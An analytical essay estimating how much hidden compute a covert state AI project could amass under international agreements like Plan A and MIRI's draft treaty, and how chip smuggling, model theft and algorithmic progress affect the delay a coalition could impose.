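The main published attempt to put numbers into such a calculation is a branch of Plan A in which the Chinese Communist Party hides a data center under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. One of the scenario's authors told a reader that the data center holds about 500,000 H100e. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are doing AI research. A smuggled stock of half a million is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

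Astral Codex Ten, whose author Scott Alexander wrote some of Plan A's text, reports that a covert project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Both the inputs and the result are second-hand, taken from comments and summaries. The full calculation is in the team's covert project supplement.

If we use only the chip numbers from the Plan A author's reply, the power law gives a much longer delay. The covert project has half a million H100e, and the world's developers use 100 million for research, which is 200 times as many. With a = 0.7, the delay factor is 200^0.7, or about 41. If the world's developers were a year from an intelligence explosion, the covert project would therefore need about 41 years. It would need 24 years with a = 0.6 and 69 years with a = 0.8.

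The most likely explanation is the choice of reference program. The 100 million H100e are split among many competing developers, so no single one can use them all. According to a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that appears to come from the team, the covert project has about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. Since 30^0.7 is about 11, if a leading lab was one year from superintelligence, the covert project would be about 11 years away. One year also fits the scenario, where the deal comes in 2029 and superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. If the comment refers to the 500,000 H100e project and to a single lab, that lab has about 15 million H100e of research compute, which is plausible given the world total of 100 million.

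Another combination gives nearly the same answer. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of a decade is for a rival that has hidden 1.5 percent of compute, or 3 million H100e out of 200 million. That is one thirty-third of all research compute, which implies a slowdown of about 12 times. So the estimate could describe a small project compared with one lab, or a project six times as large compared with all labs combined.

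The difference between 0.25 percent (500,000 out of 200 million) and 1.5 percent comes partly from the choice of denominator. Astral Codex Ten first gives 98.5 percent as the share of all existing chips that governments could track down, but later applies that figure to China's chips alone. If the hidden 1.5 percent is a share of China's stock, and China has a tenth of the world's compute, the hidden chips amount to only 300,000 H100e.

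The worldwide reading fits the team's other publications better. Readers' comments on *Additional research for Plan A* quote the supplement's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5 percent figure is roughly the pessimistic end of that range. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the median as roughly 0.5 percent. A comment on the research agenda gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, which would be 0.5 percent of 300 million. At recent growth rates, the world stock would grow from 200 to 300 million in about four months, so the two medians agree if the deal starts a few months into 2029.

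The delays in the table below assume that a = 0.7 and that the reference lab has 15 million H100e of research compute and is one year from an intelligence explosion.

| Hidden share | Share of what | H100e, if the world has 200 million | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end of the interval) | World compute | 200,000 | 21 years |
| 1.5% | China's compute, if a tenth of the world's | 300,000 | 15 years |
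| 0.25% (the covert branch) | World compute | 500,000 | 11 years |
| 0.5% (median) | World compute | 1 million | 7 years |
| 1.4% (high end of the interval) | World compute | 2.8 million | 3 years |
| 1.5% | World compute | 3 million | 3 years |

If the reference lab is the right size, the estimate of more than a decade holds only for a covert project at most half the team's median size. A project with 1.5 million H100e would need about five years. These figures are reconstructed from a few rounded numbers, and the team's model surely includes more than a single power law. Still, "more than a decade" is better treated as one branch of a scenario than as the typical result.

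The starting point could also move the result in either direction. In the growth law, the slowdown multiplies the time the remaining work takes, so with an 11-fold slowdown, each month of progress a covert project starts with saves it 11 months. According to a reply in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the scenario's deal begins a year before AI can fully automate coding, and covert projects become much more worrying if it begins after that point. Algorithms that leak from the coalition's labs also shorten the delay, because the covert project doesn't have to discover them.

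Two estimates from the team take some account of these complications and of the chance that the coalition finds the project. The comment with the 30-fold gap gives about a 10 percent chance that such a project would reach AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being caught. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk from covert projects at around 20 percent. The higher figure also covers a project that is only on track to overtake the coalition and forces the coalition to abandon its slow pace. Both estimates are judgements and do not follow from the formulas.

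### Fewer chips also mean smaller models

A model's capability depends on both its software and the amount of compute used to train it, but the calculation so far has treated software as the same thing as capability. A rival that knows the same algorithms as a leading lab, but has a thirtieth of the chips, will train a smaller and weaker model. To match the lab, it needs better software than the lab's.

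A simple way to include this is to suppose that capability depends on the product

software efficiency × training compute

With R times less training compute, the rival needs R times the software efficiency. It has to do all the research that the reference lab would do to reach the dangerous capability, and then keep going until its software is R times better still:

rival's time = R^a × (T_ref + time the reference lab would take to improve its software another R-fold)

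Suppose R is 30. Algorithmic efficiency has recently tripled each year, and at that rate a 30-fold gain takes about 3.1 years. A lab with fully automated research would need about five months at eight times the recent pace, which is Davidson and Houlden's median for the start of full automation. The covert project's time then rises from 11 years to 15, or to 19 if automated research is only four times as fast as the recent pace. At the eightfold pace, the same handicap lengthens the time for a project with a tenth of the lab's compute from five years to a little over six.

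The rival can offset part of this disadvantage by training for longer. If it trains one model for a year where the lab would take three months, it needs software 7.5 times better instead of 30 times, and the 15 years fall to about 13. The calculation may also count the same disadvantage twice, if the AI Futures Project's speed exponent already accounts for the benefit of training larger models.

Smaller models make it easier for the coalition to stay ahead. If both sides have equally good algorithms, a 30-fold advantage in training compute equals about three years of software progress at the recent pace. The coalition keeps that advantage even if it slows its algorithmic research, and a rival that learns the coalition's algorithms can't copy its chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives this as a reason for the coalition to make progress mainly by adding compute.

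### Stolen models

Theft can cancel much of this. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, so a rival that copies a leading model's weights gets the result of all the compute used to train it. The rival then has a large model without having the chips to train one, and needs to do only the work that remains between that model and the dangerous capability.

How long that takes depends on how far the coalition had come. With a = 0.7, and leaving aside the problem of training a successor on fewer chips, the rival would need:

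| Work left after the theft, at a leading lab's full speed | Rival with a thirtieth of the lab's compute | Rival with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11 years | 5 years |
| 6 months | 5.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 months | 2.7 years | 15 months |
| 1 month | 11 months | 5 months |

The successor problem would lengthen most of these times, because a rival that steals a model as large as the lab's still has to train or improve the next one with its own chips. But if the stolen model already has the dangerous capability, there is no delay, and the rival's chips limit only how many copies it can run.

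A coalition that keeps improving its models to stay ahead of a covert project also makes them more valuable to steal, so staying ahead conflicts with buying time. In Plan A, the coalition raises its models to the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s and then pauses for years. Anyone who stole such a model during the pause would have a research staff as capable as top human experts.

A single theft does less harm to a coalition that only wants to stay ahead than to one that wants to delay its rival. The theft wipes out the head start, but a coalition with more than the stay-ahead share immediately starts to pull away again. A coalition that wants to delay its rival can't recover the time that the theft takes off the delay.

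Plan A therefore relies heavily on security. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centers' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that the coalition could defend 90 percent of model weights if it published its research in full, and 99.9 percent if it sealed researchers and auditors off from outside contact. These averages are a little misleading for theft, because one complete copy of the best model would be enough to put a rival in the table above.

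The rival may not even need the weights. It could put its research questions to a model that the coalition sells legally, or use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. The argument in the comment on the 30-fold gap depends on inference monitoring, meaning checks on what customers use the models for, making secret AI research of this kind very hard. No monitoring that strict exists today. Kokotajlo says that Chinese developers already learn from American models through distillation, and he assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated every American AI company. If he is right, a coalition facing a covert Chinese project should expect little or no head start when the agreement begins.

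## How gains in algorithmic efficiency move the threshold

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises every year as developers find better methods. How far this raises the share of compute the coalition must control depends on who gets the improvements. If Chinese intelligence can read the notes of every American AI company, as Kokotajlo assumes, a better training method invented in California may soon be running on hidden chips in China.

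### Who gets the improvement

With a speed exponent of 0.7, a coalition that develops AI at a tenth of the speed its chips allow needs 27 times the rival's research compute to stay ahead, or 96 percent of the total. Now suppose somebody invents a method that lets each chip run ten times as many experiments and AI workers.

If both sides have the method, a 27-to-1 advantage in computing power is still enough, because every chip on either side counts for ten. But a coalition that wants delay is worse off, because delay depends on the rival's absolute capacity. If a reference program with a million H100e is a year from the dangerous capability, a coalition that wants to hold a rival back for ten years could leave it about 37,000 H100e before the invention but only 3,700 afterwards. With a world stock of 20 million H100e, the share the coalition must control for this delay rises from 99.8 to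 99.98 percent.

If the coalition alone has the method, it needs 2.7 times the rival's compute, or 73 percent of the total, which is about the share the United States has on its own. This doesn't delay the rival, though, and the coalition keeps its wider margin only while the method stays secret.

If a rival keeps a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency to itself, the required ratio of the coalition's computing power to the rival's rises to 270 to 1, or 99.6 percent of their combined total. The same gain would shorten Plan A's covert project from about 11 years with ordinary methods to a little over two.

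| Who has the tenfold gain | Chips needed to stay ahead | Stay-ahead share | Chips the rival may have under a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 27:1 | 96% | 37,000 H100e |
| Both sides | 27:1 | 96% | 3,700 H100e |
| Coalition only | 2.7:1 | 73% | 37,000 H100e |
| Rival only | 270:1 | 99.6% | 3,700 H100e |

A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency is only roughly equivalent to ten times the compute. A method that cuts the compute needed to run AI workers, but not experiments, increases only the rival's labor. If labor and experiments have equal weight, a tenfold gain of this kind raises the rival's research effort about threefold, and the coalition needs a compute advantage of 85 to 1 instead of 270 to 1.

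The coalition might also have found the same gain itself before long, in which case the rival has a head start and not a lasting multiplier. But if the coalition makes progress slowly, that head start could be nearly permanent. If efficiency normally triples each year, a tenfold gain is about 2.1 years of progress. At a tenth of the normal pace, the coalition would take about 21 years to catch up.

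### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared language models by how well they predict text and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy fell about threefold a year. This historical average mostly reflects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of about sixfold a year, with very wide uncertainty. They based this estimate on scores across many benchmarks, which can also reflect improvements made after pretraining.

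A third estimate, of "catch-up" progress, is much higher. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once a leading model has reached it. In December 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, estimated that this compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Unlike the leader, followers know the goal is reachable, can read about the methods, and can train on the leader's outputs.

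These rates compound quickly. The table shows how long it would take before a capability that now needs a training run of 10^26 FLOP could be achieved with a smaller one. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The two smaller sizes are the thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement.

| Yearly gain | Fall in required compute over five years | Years until the capability needs 10^24 FLOP | Years until it needs 10^22 FLOP |
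|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 240 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6x | 7,800 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16x | 1 million times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60x | 780 million times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The same arithmetic applies to the 37,000 H100e that a coalition could leave a rival under a ten-year delay. After five years of shared gains, the limit would be about 150 H100e if efficiency grew 3x a year, and about five if it grew 6x. At 16x, the limit would be a small fraction of one chip. That result is absurd, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the catch-up rate over many years.

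The catch-up rate also doesn't apply to a capability that nobody has reached yet, because followers can copy only what the leader has already done. If an agreement stopped the leading developers tomorrow, a rate of 16x or more might describe how quickly others could match today's best models. After that, the followers would have to make their own discoveries, and 3x or 6x a year would probably overstate their progress, since both figures come from years when a whole industry was doing research on a rapidly growing stock of chips.

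### What followers pick up from leaders

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, help show how far algorithmic gains spread. Epoch AI's comparisons put the best of them months behind the frontier, though many come from Chinese companies with much less compute than the American leaders. MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly guesses that an American pause might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

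Followers could hardly stay this close on their own. The researchers interviewed for AI 2027 guessed that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall another five months behind each year, or more than a year over three years. Since followers do keep up, much of their progress must come from the leaders, through published papers, departing employees and the answers of stronger models.

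A covert project could use some of these channels more easily than others. It could read papers and download open models, but it would have more trouble hiring well-known researchers or sending millions of questions to a competitor's model unnoticed. Open-weight developers also have customers who find their mistakes. Their lag therefore probably understates how far behind a hidden project would be, at least if the coalition watches its own models closely.

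### Cheap to discover, expensive to use

Many of the important ideas took very little compute to find, which is part of the coalition's problem. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open models. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in the experiments and the capacity of the hardware.

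The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at its peak rate could repeat them in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and need only a brief test. Some of those tests need many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

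Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. About half would still have been possible if governments had limited everyone to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably don't slow it in rival states either.

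The computing power needed to develop algorithmic innovations is rising, however. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the total FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow further innovation.

The result that half of the innovations survive is uncertain. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work of proving that an idea holds up in large models, so the innovations took more computing power to develop than the papers show. On the other hand, researchers working under a cap would waste less. Barnett also had no access to the private methods of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out everything after pretraining. Perhaps most importantly, he counts every innovation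 equally, and half of them might deliver much more or much less than half of the gain.

Research by Gundlach and colleagues (November 2025) suggests that the gains are very unequal. The trend from Ho and colleagues implies efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations on small models and added what they could find in other papers, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the missing gain appeared only when they compared designs at increasing scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew as training runs got bigger.

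For small models, progress over those 11 years was at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, five years of progress would cut the required compute about eightfold rather than 240-fold. Discovering the Transformer took little compute, but a developer needed many chips to get its full benefit. If most future breakthroughs are like that, a group with a few dozen chips gains little from reading the coalition's papers.

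This is much less reassuring when the rival is a state. The covert project in Plan A has 500,000 H100e, five hundred times the hardware that Barnett projects for a typical innovation in 2028. Running for three months at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, larger than any run of 2025. Such a project can use nearly every innovation that worked at the 2025 frontier, and would miss only the gains that appear at larger scales.

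How easily a rival can copy an advance depends on more than its access to chips. A new architecture or a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) fits in a few pages, and one person can remember it. It is much harder to carry away large datasets, big collections of simulated tasks for training AI agents, or software designed around a company's own hardware. Plan A's regulators would push companies toward these harder-to-copy kinds of progress where they can.

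### MIRI's answer: restrict the research

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers could do smaller runs freely. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility.

These limits fit today's methods fairly well. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, well below the 10^24 ceiling. But if efficiency triples every year, in five years the same 16 chips could do what takes nearly 5 × 10^25 FLOP now, which is within the range of the largest models of 2025. The coalition could lower its limits as methods improve, but to keep up it would have to cut the ceiling to about 4 × 10^21 within five years, which is below the level where monitoring starts today. The allowance of 16 chips would shrink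 to less than one in three years.

So the draft can't rely on the limits alone. Barnett, who co-wrote it, had already argued that caps must be paired with legal restrictions. Governments would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Inspectors would interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that developers of medium-sized models use only approved methods. A model trained with an unknown algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

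Under the rules described by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, citizens and companies of member states could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist the banned research anywhere in the world, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, partly so that rogue states would have to outbid it. If new methods appeared anyway, a technical body could tighten the thresholds immediately, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the governing council objected.

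The team concedes that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel its advantage in compute, but thinks a country with few chips would need many years. The gains for small models give this some support. A hundredfold gain takes about 11 years if efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, and a little over four if it grows threefold. But researchers made these gains while they were free to publish and mostly interested in larger models, so the rate for a determined state could be faster or slower.

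This part of the agreement would be difficult to enforce because it restricts people and ideas, which are much harder to count than chips. If one H100 can repeat the Transformer experiments overnight, data center inspectors will not find the next such experiment. The restrictions would probably work best against large organizations, where somebody is likely to reveal a violation, and worst against a few talented people whose government protects them.

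### Plan A's answer: publish the research

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. It would make almost all frontier AI research public, including code, documentation and experimental results, which the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls total research transparency. Model weights and much of the training data would stay secret. Anybody could buy time in the research data centers and run experiments on the latest models, as the companies' own staff do. The data centers' outside connections would be limited to about one megabyte per second to protect the weights, but this limit is not meant to stop algorithms from getting out and would not do so.

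Publication hands every advance to covert projects. The plan allows this on the grounds that secrecy would also leak badly. It compares publication with two more secretive arrangements. In one, researchers and auditors work inside guarded sites but can go home, and censors remove sensitive details from reports. In the other, they have to stay on site and can't communicate with the outside. The plan's very rough guesses are that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under publication, 47 percent under the first arrangement and 14 percent under the second.

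The power law gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. Suppose a covert project has a thirtieth of a leading lab's compute and must do what the lab could do in a year. Suppose also that the coalition improves its algorithms at a tenth of full speed, and that the project never spends time developing something that later leaks to it.

| Arrangement | Progress that leaks | Time the covert project needs |
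|---|---|---|
| Perfect secrecy | 0% | 11 years |
| Researchers can't leave | 14% | 9.5 years |
| Filtered reports | 47% | 7.3 years |
| Publication | 67% | 6.3 years |

On these assumptions, publication gives the coalition about one year less delay than filtered reports would, and about three years less than sealing everyone in. The guesses do not cover how long an algorithm would take to leak, and one that leaks five years late is much less useful to a rival.

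The proposal's main defense is that the coalition should have fewer new algorithms to leak. Companies now race to find better methods to set themselves apart from competitors. If they had to publish every discovery immediately, they would have less reason to pay for the research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that economists would expect published research, as a public good, to be under-supplied, and the team answered that this was intended. Governments would also ban methods they considered dangerous, and capability would come mostly from larger training runs.

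If publication leaks 67 percent and filtered reports leak 47 percent, publication helps the rival no more than filtering does, provided that publication slows research by at least 30 percent relative to filtering. To match the arrangement in which nobody can leave, publication would have to slow research by almost 80 percent.

A slowdown of 30 percent seems possible, but 80 percent would be very hard to get from incentives alone, because a company that finds a method still gets to use it first and researchers like to publish. Another commenter in the same discussion says that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

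Regulation may not slow algorithmic progress much either. A critic in that discussion imagines an Indian company publishing a dataset that supposedly makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics begin to suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter and that the paper leaves out details. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle, and by the time its talks with the Indian regulator make headway, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over what looks like a small improvement. The critic doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold this way, and would rather control chips. Regulators in other industries do lose track of small changes like the one in this example.

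Some advocates of publishing research admit that it helps covert projects, but they worry more about bad regulation. They think that if only companies and a few officials can see the evidence, the companies will dominate the argument about what is safe. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member gives some support from experience. While preparing a report on risks at AI companies, METR had to justify each question in advance, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss the answers. With open research, outsiders could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. The staff member admits that governments would have to force the companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

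Publication and filtered reports look about equally effective against covert projects alone, so the benefit to regulation could reasonably decide between them. Sealing researchers in looks better in theory, but it requires thousands of people to keep quiet for years about ideas they can carry in their heads. Publication also has the disadvantage that no government can undo it. If a published method makes existing open-weight models dangerous, anyone who has downloaded one can use it.

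### A method that needs hardly any hardware

Much of this assumes that dangerous AI will keep needing a lot of compute. One critic in the discussion of Plan A expects researchers to discover, and probably publish, a learning method efficient enough to make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. The critic quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch once such a method is known. Nothing obvious rules this out. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns to speak from far less language than any current model needs.

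This would defeat a coalition that wants delay, because no inspection system comes near the coverage it would need. If 1,000 H100e were enough to reach the dangerous capability in time, the coalition would have to control more than 99.995 percent of a world stock of 20 million. If ten were enough, it would have to control more than 99.99995 percent and would have to account for ordinary gaming computers as well.

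A coalition that wants to stay ahead would be in a better position only if it also has the method and is willing to use it. With 99 percent of the chips, it could still run 99 times as many AI researchers as everyone else together. If a rival found the method first and kept it secret, a thousandfold gain would raise the required ratio from 27:1 to about 27,000:1. Being ahead also doesn't help much if a single uncontrolled superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, as the critic believes.

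One commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden improvements in architecture that work with far less compute than the frontier have been rare. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest single advance of the past decade or so mostly benefited large training runs. Another commenter says, without giving a source, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

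But a short record is weak evidence of how often rare events happen. Suppose there had been no such jump between 2012 and 2023. Even if jumps came once a decade on average, an 11-year stretch without one would happen about a third of the time. Developers also weren't looking hard for methods that need few chips during those years. They would look harder under an agreement that limits compute, and before long AI systems could do much of the searching.

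The critic proposes punishing researchers who share advances, even with each other, and having the United States and China station officials in each other's labs. Somebody in the same thread replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could secretly run it. The critic doesn't really dispute this, and puts the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent even if only those two governments have the method. Restricting publication is meant to delay the discovery. One of Plan A's authors was open to stricter rules if governments were willing to impose them, but worried that limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

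Plan A has a weakness because it holds algorithms back while the chip stock grows. If a breakthrough came anyway, people could apply it to far more hardware. *Additional research for Plan A* also raises a variant that limits compute instead, which would leave less hardware for a breakthrough but might let algorithms improve faster.

A small program can also become dangerous gradually, without a sudden breakthrough. One of Plan A's authors describes a covert project that has around 100,000 chips and improves its algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude between 2030 and 2040, until it is a few years from automating AI research. That is a gain of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year, roughly what one would expect from a project with about 150 times fewer chips than a leading lab with 15 million H100e. The AI 2027 interviews imply that, while humans still do most of the research, having that many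 fewer chips would slow algorithmic progress about threefold, which turns a yearly gain of 3x into one of about 1.4x. At that rate the project would still become dangerous eventually, but the coalition would have ten years or more to find it.

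## Estimating how much compute could stay hidden

A covert project can use only the chips that the coalition has lost track of. To estimate how many that could be, the coalition can start from what factories have produced and subtract everything it can account for:

unexplained remainder = chips made − chips located in declared data centers − chips worn out

A declared data center is one that its owner has reported to the coalition. The remainder includes both hidden chips and any errors in the other three numbers. Those numbers are in the millions, so a small percentage error in one of them can exceed the number of chips in the project the coalition is looking for.

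### Errors in the count

Few chip designers publish how many units they sell. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, infers production from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. For most of its figures, the top of the 90 percent interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its Hopper and Blackwell chips, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium. The database leaves out smaller designers.

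Random errors in separate estimates partly cancel in the total, but bookkeeping mistakes may not. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other". The mistake had inflated its world total by about a million H100e, or 5 percent, which is about twice the half a million H100e that the covert project has in Plan A's scenario.

The compute sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A 25% error in that figure would be about 500,000 H100e, as much as the whole covert project.

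Finding the chips is harder than counting sales. Epoch AI guesses that about 4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 weren't yet running. These were presumably in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished buildings. A coalition that compared only the running chips with sales would conclude that about a fifth of the world's compute was missing.

A coalition couldn't work out how much compute is hidden from public information alone. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 its open database of chip clusters included less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for China. So a coalition would depend on owners' declarations and sellers' records.

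Worn-out chips matter little for now. At 2.5-fold annual growth, about 60 percent of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old, and Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips from its total. But worn-out chips would matter much more under an agreement that held the chip stock steady. If chips lasted six years, about a sixth of the stock would eventually retire each year, and inspectors would have to confirm that those chips had been scrapped.

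The 20 million in the example below is a real estimate, and the other figures are invented. Chips awaiting installation have their own row because they are neither in a data center nor worn out.

| Step | H100e | Error, plus or minus |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 20 million | 1 million |
| Minus chips located in declared data centers | 18 million | 200,000 |
| Minus chips worn out | 500,000 | 250,000 |
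| Minus chips awaiting installation | 1 million | 300,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 500,000 | 1.1 million |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.1 million chips. The coalition's gap of half a million chips is smaller than that, so it could reflect a large covert project or only measurement error. If the coalition gets factory records accurate to within half a percent, the production error falls to 100,000 and the combined error to 450,000. Most of the remaining error comes from estimates of scrapped and warehoused chips, which better production figures can't improve.

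Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with material they must measure because they can't count it. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If its measurements are accurate to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, could go missing within the margin of error. Sealed fuel assemblies are easier to track because inspectors can count them.

Chips, like nuclear fuel assemblies, have serial numbers, so a coalition with the makers' records could ask each buyer to produce particular chips instead of comparing two large totals. Epoch's error margins therefore overstate the uncertainty a coalition with legal powers would face, though they are a fair guide to what outsiders can establish today.

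### What smuggling reveals

Sales records stop being useful for tracking chips when a buyer secretly passes them on. American export controls have given people a reason to do this since 2022, and the resulting trade is the best available evidence of how many chips can be hidden.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, made an early estimate that around 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Starting from this figure, ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's median for the same date is 660,000. These estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because Epoch also based part of its model on CNAS's method.

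Epoch estimates the quantity in two ways. On the export side, its researchers collected indictments and news investigations that allege diversion of about 280,000 H100e in total. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This is supply accounting for a single company, and it leaves the same doubt, since the missing 50,000 may have gone to China or there may be some other explanation.

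The researchers then have to guess what fraction of smuggling ever comes to light. Their median is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, and they draw partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The choice matters a great deal. If 80 percent has come to light, allegations of 280,000 imply a total of 350,000, but if only 10 percent has, they imply 2.8 million. (The model also discounts for allegations that turn out to be false.)

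The China-side estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. Selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so reporters have been able to find dozens of sellers and ask about their business. The resulting median is about 700,000 H100e, against 530,000 from the export side. The match is encouraging, but the two intervals are so wide that a moderate disagreement would have been hard to detect.

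Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on confessions. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would be around 180,000 H100e at the value per H100e in the Supermicro case. C4ADS (2026), a report from a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined trade data with corporate data and Chinese government records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. According to Nusca (2025), American authorities have also secretly tracked AI shipments.

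Epoch's median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's compute, twice the share that Plan A assumes could stay hidden. Plan A's assumption could still hold, because smuggled chips are hidden mainly from American export officials, and their owners are probably running ordinary businesses. If China joined an agreement in good faith, it could order owners to declare these chips, and many of the chips would be easy to find in commercial data centers.

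The existing smuggled chips will also matter less as the total grows. Those 660,000 H100e would be a third of a percent of the 200 million that Plan A expects at the start of 2029. But if smuggling kept pace with sales and stayed at 3 percent, there would be 6 million smuggled H100e by then, and governments would have to trace at least half of them to cut the hidden share to 1.5 percent.

### The 98.5 and 99 percent figures

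Plan A's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips comes from a covert project supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, governments can find most chips directly because they are in giant data centers that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. They can then trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Once both countries are satisfied, they move the chips into licensed data centers that the other country's auditors can inspect.

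The 98.5 percent figure covers only chips that already exist when the agreement begins. Auditors at the few factories that make AI chips could track each new one from the start, so the uncertainty is greatest on the first day of an agreement. If the coalition controlled the factories, the hidden stock would shrink as a share of the total and gradually wear out.

Rodriguez and Cox's figure of about 99 percent is the share of compute in large data centers that governments could declare, not the share they would declare. The remaining 1 percent would mostly be in smaller places such as universities and company server rooms, whose owners may not be hiding anything. Even so, 1 percent of 200 million H100e is 2 million, four times the size of the covert project in Plan A's scenario. The coalition would have to check many legitimate small sites to rule out a covert one.

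Neither figure accounts for how hard a government tries to hide its chips. The supplement's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's compute does, since it assumes a competent Chinese effort. But according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the follow-up post to AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the range also assumes that the United States carries out its own policies competently, and it covers only the compute China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

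That last condition is weak. The United States might have strong suspicions about a project well inside the range, so the estimate is a better guide to what China could deny than to what it could keep secret. In reply to another comment, the team points out that its median of 1.5 million H100e doesn't yet account for later detection.

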